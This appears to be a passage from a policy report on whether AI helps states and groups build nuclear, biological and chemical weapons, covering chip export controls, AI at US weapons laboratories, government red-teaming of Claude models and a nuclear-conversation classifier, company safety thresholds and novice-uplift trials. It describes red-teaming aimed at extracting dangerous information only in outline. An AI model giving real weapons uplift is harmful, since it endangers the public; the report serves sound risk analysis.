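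But the comparison with the 1990s is imperfect, because the clusters of that time used ordinary processors, while Huawei's system uses specialised AI chips, which China has struggled to make in sufficient numbers. Buyers also need more computing power now. Seventy ordinary processors were enough for the Avalon cluster at Los Alamos, but the developer of a leading AI model needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, so a shortage will affect it even if smuggling is widespread.

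Lewis's argument about substitution is stronger, although China would have pursued substitution anyway. Its national chip fund has raised close to $100 billion, about half of it in 2014 and 2019, before the 2022 rule, and the rest in 2024. But the controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy Huawei's chips than any government subsidy could, because they could no longer count on getting Nvidia's. This is a real drawback, and it will grow if Chinese factories improve. So far, the controls have given the United States several years in which its companies had far more computing power, which is more than the MTOPS thresholds achieved in their last years.

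Nuclear weapons are a different case, because a weapons laboratory needs far fewer chips than a company training a leading AI model. Leaks in the controls that are too small to help Moonshot could considerably help the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which also gets priority for Chinese-made chips. The Pentagon's estimate of China's stockpile rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads by mid-2024. That growth depended on fissile material and factories, so it is not evidence of whether Chinese designers were short of computing power. But China's LineShine is now the world's fastest supercomputer, on a test that uses 64-bit numbers. If Chinese weapons designers lack anything their American counterparts have, it is more likely to be the results of a thousand nuclear tests than computing power.

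## AI in the American weapons laboratories

The American laboratories have those test results, and since 2025 they have been running commercial AI models on a classified network with access to some of their most sensitive weapons data. Officials have published a fair amount about this work. The published material is useful evidence of what AI adds to an established programme, but most of it comes from agencies and companies with good reasons to praise the results.

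In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would give about 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories access to its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. In May an OpenAI representative with armed guards brought the parameters of the o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, according to a press report quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. By August the model was running on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that the three weapons laboratories share. Venado had moved to a classified network earlier that year.

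Officials described a broad range of purposes. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said it would use Venado to study how plutonium ages and to guard against biological threats, among other things. The acting head of NNSA, which oversees the weapons laboratories, said they were already using AI to analyse measurements, plan experiments and improve the running of their facilities. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* lists deterrence and stockpile modernisation among the laboratory's uses of AI. One of its examples is a camera system that checks 3D-printed parts for small flaws during printing.

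Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) compares the new tools to the punched-card machines of the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos once gave the same problem to those machines and to a team of people with desk calculators. The people kept up for two days, then tired and fell behind. Anyone could repeat and check the machines' arithmetic, but a language model can give a fluent answer that is wrong. In Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, says that many people wrongly treat AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth". The weapons laboratories are better placed than most users to catch its mistakes, because they have experienced designers and can compare its answers with measured results.

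### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data to AI tools, in a programme called the Genesis Mission. Its stated aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Vox put the programme's size at $320 million in April 2026, while *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) put it at $5 billion in July. These figures differ so much that they probably measure different things.

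Much of the programme is civilian. Horwath reports that Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 projects, in fields such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. But seven of the 26 research challenges that the department published concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American. Three of the seven are about detecting nuclear attacks, tracing radioactive material to its source and spotting illicit movements of it. The others are closer to the weapons themselves:

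- searching decades of records from tests and experiments, some of them handwritten or on film
- scheduling and steering experiments at facilities such as the one at Los Alamos that X-rays mock weapons
- planning safety at hazardous production sites, partly to speed up production
- improving the handover from the people who design weapons to the people who make them

Brandon Williams, who now heads NNSA, described more ambitious aims in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026). He wrote that the Genesis Mission will be used to "improve warhead designs", find new materials and speed up production. He also wants to devise weapons that the government does not already plan to build. That goes further than stockpile stewardship, which began as a way to keep tested designs reliable. Williams thinks AI can help design and build warheads, but he said only the president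 may decide to use them.

NNSA is also buying computers to run AI. In July 2026 it announced two for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with Nvidia processors. NNSA (2026) expects them to be fully in use in 2027 and 2028. They will run conventional simulations as well as AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Williams said that machines like these would cut the time needed for discovery "from months to minutes". Neither machine is in use yet, so this is a hope, and even a large increase in speed would shorten only the time spent waiting for a computer.

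Los Alamos says it worked with Nvidia on the design of the processors and improved their performance by asking for faster access to memory. If so, it had more influence on the internal design of its machines than the laboratories usually had during the Cold War.

### Security and dependence on suppliers

The partnerships give foreign spies more targets. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts that the classified weapons networks are isolated from outside networks but warns that they can still be attacked. Its greater concern is the unclassified systems around them, where laboratories and companies prepare data and train models together. An intruder there might steal a company's unreleased model and also learn something about weapons research. As more universities and companies share the laboratories' data, an attacker can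 also target the partner with the weakest security.

CSIS adds that the United States might mistake commercial theft for spying on its nuclear weapons and retaliate more harshly as a result. It gives no example of this happening, and fear of such a mistake might make some governments more careful. The ordinary risk of theft is better supported, because OpenAI has reported breaches of its internal systems and FBI officials have warned that China and other states are targeting American AI companies.

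Another drawback of depending on private companies is that a laboratory could lose a model it relies on through a dispute in which it has no part. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had also supplied models to the national laboratories. In early 2026 it refused to drop its ban on using them for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out its technology within six months. By March, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026), the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company. The projects at stake included a joint tool for recognising when people are using AI to seek nuclear weapons knowledge. The dispute began at the Pentagon, which does not run the weapons laboratories.

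### Aires Tide

The most detailed public example of AI in this work is Aires Tide, a test vehicle with no warhead that NNSA announced in June 2026 and displayed on the National Mall in Washington. The 11-foot-long cone carries instruments to measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* describes it as a demonstration of a concept, "not for production".

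Staff at the three weapons laboratories and a factory in Kansas City developed the vehicle together. They used AI to arrange its interior and to help it withstand heat and stress, and they 3D-printed its body. In May 2026 they dropped two smaller versions from a balloon at 32,000 feet over Utah. They recovered one, according to SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, an interview with two of the project's leaders. Airliners fly at about that height, so the drops cannot have produced anything like the heat of a warhead returning from space. The drops tested whether the vehicles flew steadily and the instruments worked, but the engineers learned little from them about how well the design copes with extreme heat.

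Williams compared the project to the Manhattan Project, according to Fox News' *Trump admin unveils 11-foot-tall, AI-designed nuclear test flight vehicle* (2026). The official claims about cost and time are more useful, but they do not quite agree on time. NNSA (2026) said the laboratories had developed Aires Tide "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". Sandia gives the same figure for cost, but reports that the team designed, built and tested several vehicles in the five months from October 2025 to March 2026, and that this would normally take about two years. That is a little under five times as fast.

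NNSA may have been comparing only the manufacturing, or it may have had a slower project in mind. The speedup also depends on which end date is used. Sandia's five months ended before the drops in May, and the time from October to the drops was between seven and eight months. If the usual two years includes a flight test, Aires Tide was only about three times as fast.

Daniel Turner, who led the work at Sandia, told SIGNAL Media that the laboratory has records of similar projects to compare this one with, so the comparison is more than a guess. But when NNSA and Sandia announced the results, neither named the earlier projects or gave the costs in dollars, so outsiders cannot tell whether the older vehicles had to meet stricter requirements.

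### How much of the gain came from AI

Aires Tide differed from an ordinary project in at least three ways. The engineers used AI in the design, printed the body instead of making it by traditional methods, and worked on a high-priority demonstration that did not have to lead to a product. The laboratories have not said how much each difference contributed.

AI mainly saved engineers' time. Turner said engineers usually have to set up and evaluate each possible design by hand, which can take up nearly all their time. On Aires Tide, an AI model did much of this work and gave them a choice of designs. This saving is believable, but it applies only to the design stage. AI could explain the whole reduction from 24 months to five only if it had saved 19 months of design work and the printer had saved nothing.

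The printer produced the whole body in less than six days by making seven nested pieces at once, which Sandia says significantly reduced both time and cost. Turner said that with standard manufacturing the job "would take us forever". Printing is probably the main reason for the lower cost, especially as both official cost claims compare the project with traditional manufacturing. The two technologies also complement each other, since a printer can make complicated shapes generated by an AI model that a traditional workshop might refuse to attempt. Some of the gain may therefore come from using them together rather than from either one alone.

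The effect of the unusual procedures is harder to judge. Aires Tide was the flagship demonstration of a White House programme, so the team could presumably get computers, printers and decisions faster than an ordinary project. Parts for a real weapon must also go through checks that a demonstration can skip. But Turner said the main difficulty was sharing design files between the sites, which suggests that the laboratories also faced ordinary bureaucratic delays.

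The laboratories could measure AI's contribution by having two teams design the same vehicle, one with AI and one without, and printing both designs on the same machine. Until someone does this, the figures of seven and 15 are evidence only of the combined effect of AI and the other methods used, and they come from one project that the government chose to publicise.

AI's contribution may grow, however. SIGNAL Media identifies the model as "OpenAI Version 3", presumably the o3 that Los Alamos installed in 2025. Far more capable models have since appeared, and a team using one for the same job might save considerably more time.

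### Who else could expect the same gain

Sandia suggests that the methods behind Aires Tide could one day let designers create new weapons systems far faster and at far lower cost. This is plausible for casings, supports and test equipment, which engineers can quickly build, test and correct. For a warhead's nuclear components, however, generating unfamiliar designs faster does not give anyone confidence in them without explosive tests, and it may tempt designers to depart from tested ones. Williams himself writes that warhead development is "measured in years" and that no single solution is likely to change this.

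Other established programmes, such as those of Russia, China, France and Britain, could most easily make the same gain. They would not need OpenAI's help if they could use capable models from elsewhere, and China has strong AI developers of its own. The Energy Department's 1998 finding that China stood to gain most from supercomputers may also apply to AI that helps with simulation. AI that searches old records should favour the United States and Russia, which have far more of them. AI that speeds up manufacturing would most help a country building many new weapons, such as China.

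These are inferences about what other states could do. Williams told Fox News there was "no question" that the United States was in an AI capabilities race with China. But neither a race between the two countries' AI industries nor the use of American chips in Chinese weapons research is evidence that AI has improved a Chinese warhead. Russia and China publish much less about their weapons work than the United States does, so outsiders might not learn of an equivalent of Aires Tide in either country for years.

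Williams denies that the capabilities race is an arms race. He argues that the ability to field new weapons quickly will discourage rivals from seeking an advantage with new weapons. It might, but a rival could just as reasonably respond by acquiring the same ability. The American announcements give a rival a reason to try and some evidence that the effort would be worthwhile.

A newcomer could not expect anything like the gain that NNSA reports. The Aires Tide team had El Capitan to model heat and vibration, wind tunnels, a test range, data from earlier flights and engineers who could recognise a bad design. It also had a printing centre that could print the body at the size and speed required, which the project's industrial partners could not do. If established American companies lacked the equipment, a newcomer would probably lack it too. Williams writes that not "just anyone" could tell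 the AI model to design a nuclear weapon and get something useful. OpenAI had licensed the laboratories a version with safeguards configured for national security work. Williams has an interest in reassuring the public, but his claim is consistent with the resources the project needed.

Aires Tide tested whether AI could make expert engineers faster, but newcomers might gain more from a model that explains things their own staff do not know.

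## Whether AI helps newcomers build weapons

Specialists disagree about how much explanations from AI would help a newcomer to nuclear weapons. Some think AI could stand in for scarce experts and help a state hide its programme. Others think the main barrier is still getting fissile material and the facilities to produce it, so better advice would change little.

### Replacing experts and hiding a programme

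Allison and Herzog (2025), two scholars of nuclear proliferation, make the fullest case for concern in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. They argue that hardly anyone has a commercial reason to train a language model for weapons work, but companies train general models on as much mathematics, programming and science as they can because customers pay for broad ability. The models gain some competence in weapons-related subjects as a by-product. Allison and Herzog think such models may guide less experienced staff through work that once required experts, and may help with producing fissile material as well as with weapon design.

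They also think AI could make a programme harder to detect. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have mostly watched for the production of fissile material, which needs large plants or gives off detectable traces. The final work on a weapon can be done in a small laboratory. A programme that needed fewer specialists and foreign suppliers would give outsiders less to notice, and a government that had held back for fear of being caught might reconsider.

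Allison and Herzog describe this contest with an index, which is a concealment score minus a detection score. They start concealment at 20 and detection at 50, which gives −30. A result above zero would favour the concealing state. If detection stayed at 50, concealment would have to rise to two and a half times its starting score to bring the index to zero. They assume that concealment improves along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. They assume that detection improves in occasional jumps, because governments have tended to invest in it after a shock, such as the discovery in 1991 of how much of Iraq's programme inspectors had missed. The scores are assumed rather than measured, and Allison and Herzog present the index as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. Its results depend on how much AI helps with concealment, which is the point in dispute.

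Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) also worry about small groups. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written from Los Alamos, they argue that AI is reducing the talent, materials and time needed to create serious threats. They concede that AI does not yet appear to let individuals or small groups threaten a nation's survival, but warn that this may reflect only the current state of the technology.

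Part of their argument is that an AI system can try a thousand approaches to a problem for a few hundred dollars, so it is worth using even if each attempt will probably fail. They apply this to problems whose answers are easy to check. In codebreaking, for example, anyone can multiply two numbers to see whether they are the factors of a third. Checking a weapon design is expensive, and a newcomer with a thousand designs would have no test results to help it tell the good ones from the bad.

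### Material as the barrier

In a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that the Manhattan Project scientists understood before the first test that there was no essential "secret" the United States could keep to stop other countries from building a bomb. Governments have therefore concentrated on controlling fissile material. Panda was writing about the lessons of nuclear history for AI policy and did not estimate how much AI would help a weapons programme. But if a determined state could always work out a design, a tool that helps it do so sooner does not remove the main obstacle, which is getting the fissile material.

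The AI company Anthropic came to a similar view of its own models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, it said that its weapons analysis now concentrated on chemical and biological weapons because knowledge can speed up their development much more. It described nuclear and radiological threats as "more bottlenecked by access to materials".

Another reason for doubt is that states may use AI badly. Allison and Herzog cite the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who found that earlier programmes struggled to absorb complicated new technology because they lacked tacit knowledge and had weak institutions. They reply that AI is a general commercial product, so most states will already have people who are used to it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobby drone racers became the core of the military's drone operations. This is a fair answer about skill with AI, but it doesn't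 address weak institutions, since engineers who are afraid to report failures will still be afraid when they have AI.

The two sides are partly describing different newcomers. Allison and Herzog mainly have in mind a state that can afford a programme and wants to keep it secret. Such a state would still need a plant to produce fissile material, but AI might help it finish sooner or make it more willing to begin. A small group could not realistically build such a plant, so design advice would matter only if the group already had fissile material. Theodore Taylor, the former Los Alamos designer, thought in the 1970s that a group with the material could make a crude bomb using the knowledge then available.

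How much AI helps also depends on the kind of weapon. In 1998 the US Energy Department found that personal computers were adequate for a newcomer's first simple designs, so AI has little to add to those calculations. Improving on a first weapon is harder, but a shortage of test results would limit what a state could do with AI, just as it limits the value of a supercomputer.

The argument about material is weaker if it treats material and knowledge as separate barriers, because producing fissile material takes extensive know-how. Iraq's shortage of skilled people held back both production and design, so an AI system that did some of the work of the missing experts would have helped with producing material, the main barrier.

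However, needing fewer experts would do less to hide a programme than Allison and Herzog imply. Only about a fifth of the British programme's non-industrial staff in 1952 worked on the weapon itself. A state could do without most of its designers and still have a plant that satellites and informants might find. AI seems more likely to affect how quickly a capable state builds a weapon, and perhaps how many states try, than to enable people to build one if they could not otherwise get the material.

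### Government testing and the nuclear classifier

The United States has been testing commercial AI models for nuclear risks since at least April 2024, when NNSA, which oversees the weapons laboratories, began working with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) first reported the arrangement that November. NNSA's staff spent a year red teaming Anthropic's Claude models, which meant trying to get dangerous information out of them in a secure environment. Anthropic needed the government's help because judging the answers required classified information it couldn't access.

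In August 2025 Anthropic and the US Department of Energy announced a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), AI companies find it hard to tell legitimate researchers from people who want to build a bomb.

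NNSA drew up a list of warning signs and kept its classification level low enough for Anthropic to see it. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, then tested it on artificial prompts so that the government would not have to see Anthropic's customers' conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2 per cent correctly.

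These are good results from a small test. The detection rate and overall accuracy together imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were worrying, which leaves only about 80 harmless prompts if there were 300 in total. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4 per cent of harmless conversations could, with a little luck, get through 80 without a mistake. In real use, harmless conversations vastly outnumber worrying ones. If, to use invented numbers, one nuclear conversation in a thousand were worrying and the classifier wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the rest, it would raise about 30 false alarms for each real case.

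The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of its traffic. During a period of conflict in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is useful evidence that it works on prompts its developers did not write for it, but not that it would catch someone trying to avoid attention.

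Heidy Khlaaf called the project security theatre. She has a background in nuclear safety and is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. According to the institute's summary of her objection, a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude wasn't trained on nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This is a strong point about secrets, but a newcomer could also gain from having a model explain published material. Livermore's experiment with inexperienced physicists in the 1960s suggested that published material could take capable people a long way towards a weapon design. NNSA's tests were meant to find out whether Claude's explanations are good enough to matter.

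### What outsiders cannot check

The results of those tests are not public. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, that it ran no nuclear evaluations of its own and did not publish NNSA's findings. OpenAI ran some nuclear tests on its o1 model in 2024, but it used only unclassified information and acknowledged that a full assessment would need the Energy Department.

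Outsiders therefore cannot find out what NNSA asked, how the models scored or whether their answers were better than a textbook's. They also cannot judge the list of warning signs behind the classifier. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since publishing a model's best answers would itself be dangerous. But it leaves the public relying on an agency and a company that both benefit if their partnership looks necessary and successful.

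Independent researchers would have trouble filling the gap, because American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. *AI “Born Secret”?*, an article from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), discusses what this rule could mean for AI models. It describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public sources in 1976. The government then classified his work. Courts have never settled how far the rule binds private citizens. A researcher who tested a model thoroughly and published the answers would be taking both a legal and a moral risk.

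The government could release more without giving away anything useful to weapon builders. GAO did this in 1998, when it summarised the Energy Department's study of supercomputers without the technical detail. A similar summary for AI models would let outsiders compare the nuclear risk with other risks.

The partnership is also in doubt for political reasons. The Energy Department reviewed its contracts with Anthropic in early 2026, which put the classifier and other projects at risk.

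### Nuclear risk in company safety frameworks

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that define which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. These used to group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. Anthropic (2023) introduced its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop such weapons. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education. Anthropic says it concentrated first on biological weapons because of their possible consequences.

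Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and its weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, takes the same approach. Nuclear weapons could still fall under a separate threshold for models that can automate the work of large, first-rate research teams, because Anthropic cites weapons development as an example of a field where such automation would be dangerous. The company judged Mythos 5.1 to be well short of that threshold.

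Anthropic still includes radiological and nuclear threats in the framework it wrote to comply with a California law, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks out of the categories it formally tracks and into a group that needs more research. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 still treated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together.

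Giving nuclear weapons a lower priority makes sense for a company mainly worried about individuals and small groups, who are the least likely to get fissile material, but less sense for one worried about states. The threshold Anthropic introduced in 2025 was aimed at state programmes of moderate means, for which nuclear uplift is most plausible, and the rewritten policy has no equivalent threshold for nuclear weapons.

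Public reports of misuse are of little use in judging that risk. Anthropic (2026) sorted the malicious activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 into seven areas, which included biological misuse and the development of conventional weapons, but not nuclear weapons. The absence of nuclear weapons is mildly reassuring about careless users, but a state trying to hide a weapons programme would probably not ask an American company's chatbot for help when it could run a model on its own computers.

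### Why biological and chemical weapons differ

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' discussion of AI and nuclear risks warned against treating the dangers from different weapons of mass destruction as interchangeable. The weapons differ mainly in their materials. Microbes, unlike uranium, multiply, and hospitals, universities and industry commonly use much of the equipment for growing them. Many chemicals that could contribute to a weapon also have civilian uses. Governments control the most dangerous biological and chemical materials, but they cannot rely on restricting a single scarce ingredient, as they do with nuclear weapons.

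Knowledge and skill therefore make up more of the barrier. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it killed 13 people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Its attempts to use biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares Aum with several state programmes and concludes that even well-funded teams struggled because expertise in this field is hard to acquire and transfer. If she is right, a tool that supplied the expertise would weaken the barrier that protected the public most.

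Anthropic regards biological weapons as a more serious danger than chemical weapons because an outbreak could spread by itself. It thinks a chemical attack would be less likely to cause as much harm.

### The uplift trials

Researchers can measure uplift by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet, then comparing how well they do. OpenAI and the think tank RAND each published such a study in January 2024, and Anthropic later ran its own trials. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a trial in a laboratory and published the results as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

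| Trial | Who took part | Model | What they did | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 12 teams of about three people | Models available in 2023 | Wrote plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI | 50 experts and 50 students | GPT-4 | Answered written questions | Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students; neither gain was significant |
| Anthropic | Groups with and without Claude | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Wrote plans over two days | Average score of 63 per cent with Claude and 25 per cent without |
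| Active Site | 153 novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | Worked in a laboratory | 5.2 per cent finished the main series of tasks with AI and 6.6 per cent without |

The first two trials are now mainly of historical interest. The models tested were much weaker than current ones, and RAND had so few teams that it could have detected only a large effect.

In Anthropic's trials, scores improved more with each of three models released within a few months of each other in 2025. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 improved scores by a factor of 1.53, Sonnet 4 by 1.70 and Opus 4 by 2.53. The company had set 2.8 as the level that would call for stronger safeguards. Opus 4 fell just short, but the margin of error included that level, and Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. Even so, every plan contained mistakes serious enough to make it fail.

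*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a larger gain among novices working on biology problems that can be done at a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without. The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices were failing to get the models' best answers or were rejecting good ones.

The laboratory trial produced a very different result. Of the 77 people who had AI models, four completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. So few people finished in either group that this measure could not have detected a modest benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. On one of them, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without, a difference close to statistical significance. After combining the tasks, the researchers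 estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have been a slight hindrance or a considerable help.

Participants in that trial used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have surpassed. On a multiple-choice test of practical virology, human experts average 22 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48 per cent on it in February 2026, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent in September on a slightly updated version. Models have become better at answering questions, which they were already good at, but we can't tell from these scores how many more novices would now succeed in the laboratory.

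Anthropic now treats both Mythos 5.1 and the cheaper Claude Opus 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company calls this a cautious assumption, since it is hard to be sure. It judges that neither model can replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon.

Some of the evidence for Mythos 5.1 comes from a defensive exercise in which five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours on protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists. They scored slightly higher than the other three, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best of the other three beat one of the plant disease specialists on every measure. Most of the participants thought the task would have been impossible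 without the model. The exercise suggests that AI can largely make up for a biologist's lack of specialist training. It is weaker evidence about novices, because all five biologists had years of training and nobody had to carry out a plan.

The experts who tested the model for dangerous uses disagreed about it. Two chemists thought it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero out of four. Anthropic says it is hard to tell from test results how much a model would help someone over months of real work. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the company's decision, has asked for more tests with human participants and for independent assessments of the risk.

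### Coaching and tacit knowledge

MacKenzie and Spinardi based their argument about tacit knowledge on a time when people without an experienced colleague had to rely on documents. The argument needs testing again because a language model, unlike a document, can answer questions at any hour and suggest why an experiment failed.

Part of what people call tacit knowledge is information that could be written down but that the people doing the work don't have. An experienced technician may know the usual cause of a fault but never have written it down because nobody asked. If people elsewhere have described the same fault, a model may be able to identify the cause too. Such advice might have saved Iran's engineers some of the weeks they spent tracing their centrifuge failures.

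Manual skill is different, because a coach can describe a movement but the learner still has to practise it. The trials fit this distinction fairly well. AI models greatly improved what novices could write or work out at a computer, but had a much smaller and less certain effect on what they could do with their hands. The comparison is inexact because the trials used different people, tasks and models. A longer laboratory trial with current models could still show a large effect, which would be strong evidence against the tacit-knowledge argument, at least for biology.

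Judgement is the hardest part to replace. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found that it made optimistic plans, gave some figures that turned out to be guesses, and readily corrected itself when challenged. People who knew the subject caught more of the errors, while others carried them forward. A novice therefore needs some of the knowledge the model is supposed to supply. Better models will make fewer such errors, but users who can't recognise the remaining ones will still need experiments to find them.

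The need for tacit knowledge protects the public less when newcomers can learn from failure quickly and at little expense. In biology, a novice can often repeat a failed experiment within days for little money, and an AI model could help them learn more from each attempt. This barrier is therefore likely to weaken as models improve, even if the first trials found that they made little difference in the laboratory.

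A nuclear newcomer has far fewer chances to learn this way. It can practise some of the engineering, but a full test uses up scarce fissile material and may reveal the programme. Without test results, simulation is a poor substitute for testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument is therefore still strong for reliable, compact weapons but weaker for a single crude bomb.

AI coaching could help most in a plant that produces fissile material, because the machinery runs every day and operators see their mistakes quickly. Aires Tide, the American test vehicle, showed that AI can speed up work for engineers who already have equipment, data and experienced colleagues. A state with a working civilian nuclear industry has some of those advantages and could turn advice into faster progress, but a group with only a laptop has almost none of them.

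## Whether limits on computing can contain AI uplift

If AI helps some people build weapons, governments could try to limit that help by restricting computing power, as the United States once restricted supercomputers. Goodman and colleagues set three conditions for supercomputer controls: an important need for fast machines, the skill to use them, and a practical way to withhold them. These conditions are harder to assess for AI, because training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but anyone who has the finished model can run it with very little.

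### Does the help depend on large amounts of computing?

Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and the computing used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to halt the training of more powerful AI.

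A weapons designer who relied on a supercomputer needed it for every new calculation. With AI, most of the computing happens once, during training, and produces a file of parameters. For the largest open-weight models, that file is about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The first condition therefore holds for whoever trains a model, but mostly not for whoever uses it.

Some uses do take many chips, such as running thousands of copies of a model as a research staff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a mathematical model of AI research that treats the computing available to run models much like the number of employees. A shortage of chips would limit the size of that staff even for a state that already had the model. But an engineer who wants advice on a faulty machine needs only one copy.

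The size of a training run is also an imperfect guide to danger. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticises governments for moving from treating computing as a bottleneck for leading AI research to treating it as "a proxy for weaponization risk". The criticism is strongest for specialised models, which can be very capable in one field after comparatively little training. It is weaker for general models, because more computing has reliably improved their performance across many subjects.

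### Can the people of concern use it?

In the 1990s a country needed expert programmers to get much out of a supercomputer. Training a leading AI model still takes rare expertise, and Barnett notes that fairly few researchers can meaningfully advance the field. A small group that stole 10,000 chips would therefore probably be unable to make good use of them.

Using a finished model takes much less skill, because the user can ask questions in ordinary language and the model supplies some of the missing expertise. A lack of skilled people therefore limits the usefulness of computers less than it once did, but it still matters. In the uplift trials, novices often failed to get the best answers out of the models, and they did not clearly do better in the laboratory. A state with engineers and equipment can use the same model more effectively.

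### The case for controlling chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for compute controls in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Like Egan, they start from the fact that chips are physical objects made by a few companies, so a government can keep them from a buyer much more easily than it can stop someone copying data or algorithms. Large training runs are detectable because they use thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed.

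In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compared the supply chain for AI chips with the nuclear one. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, controls goods that have both nuclear and other uses. Each of these goods has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. A training run in 2030 might also be too large to hide in a warehouse. Belfield calculated that it might need tens of millions of chips as powerful as the H100 and five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses.

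Individual chips are much harder to track than Cray supercomputers were, because Nvidia sells them by the million. But a company building a leading model needs tens of thousands of them in the same place, so officials can watch for the data centre even if they cannot follow every chip.

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, the founder of an AI data company, compare AI chips with uranium in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that states could limit the spread of nuclear weapons by securing uranium, and that states now share an interest in keeping AI chips from terrorists and small hostile states. They propose that governments track shipments, keep inventories and require chips to report their location.

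*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons object that AI has uses throughout the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies do most of the research, and experts disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when it shows that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

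The uranium comparison fails on an important point. A bomb contains its fissile material, so a state that wants a second bomb has to find more. AI chips stay in the data centre after training, but someone who copies the model gets the benefit of all that computing without ever having had the chips used to train it.

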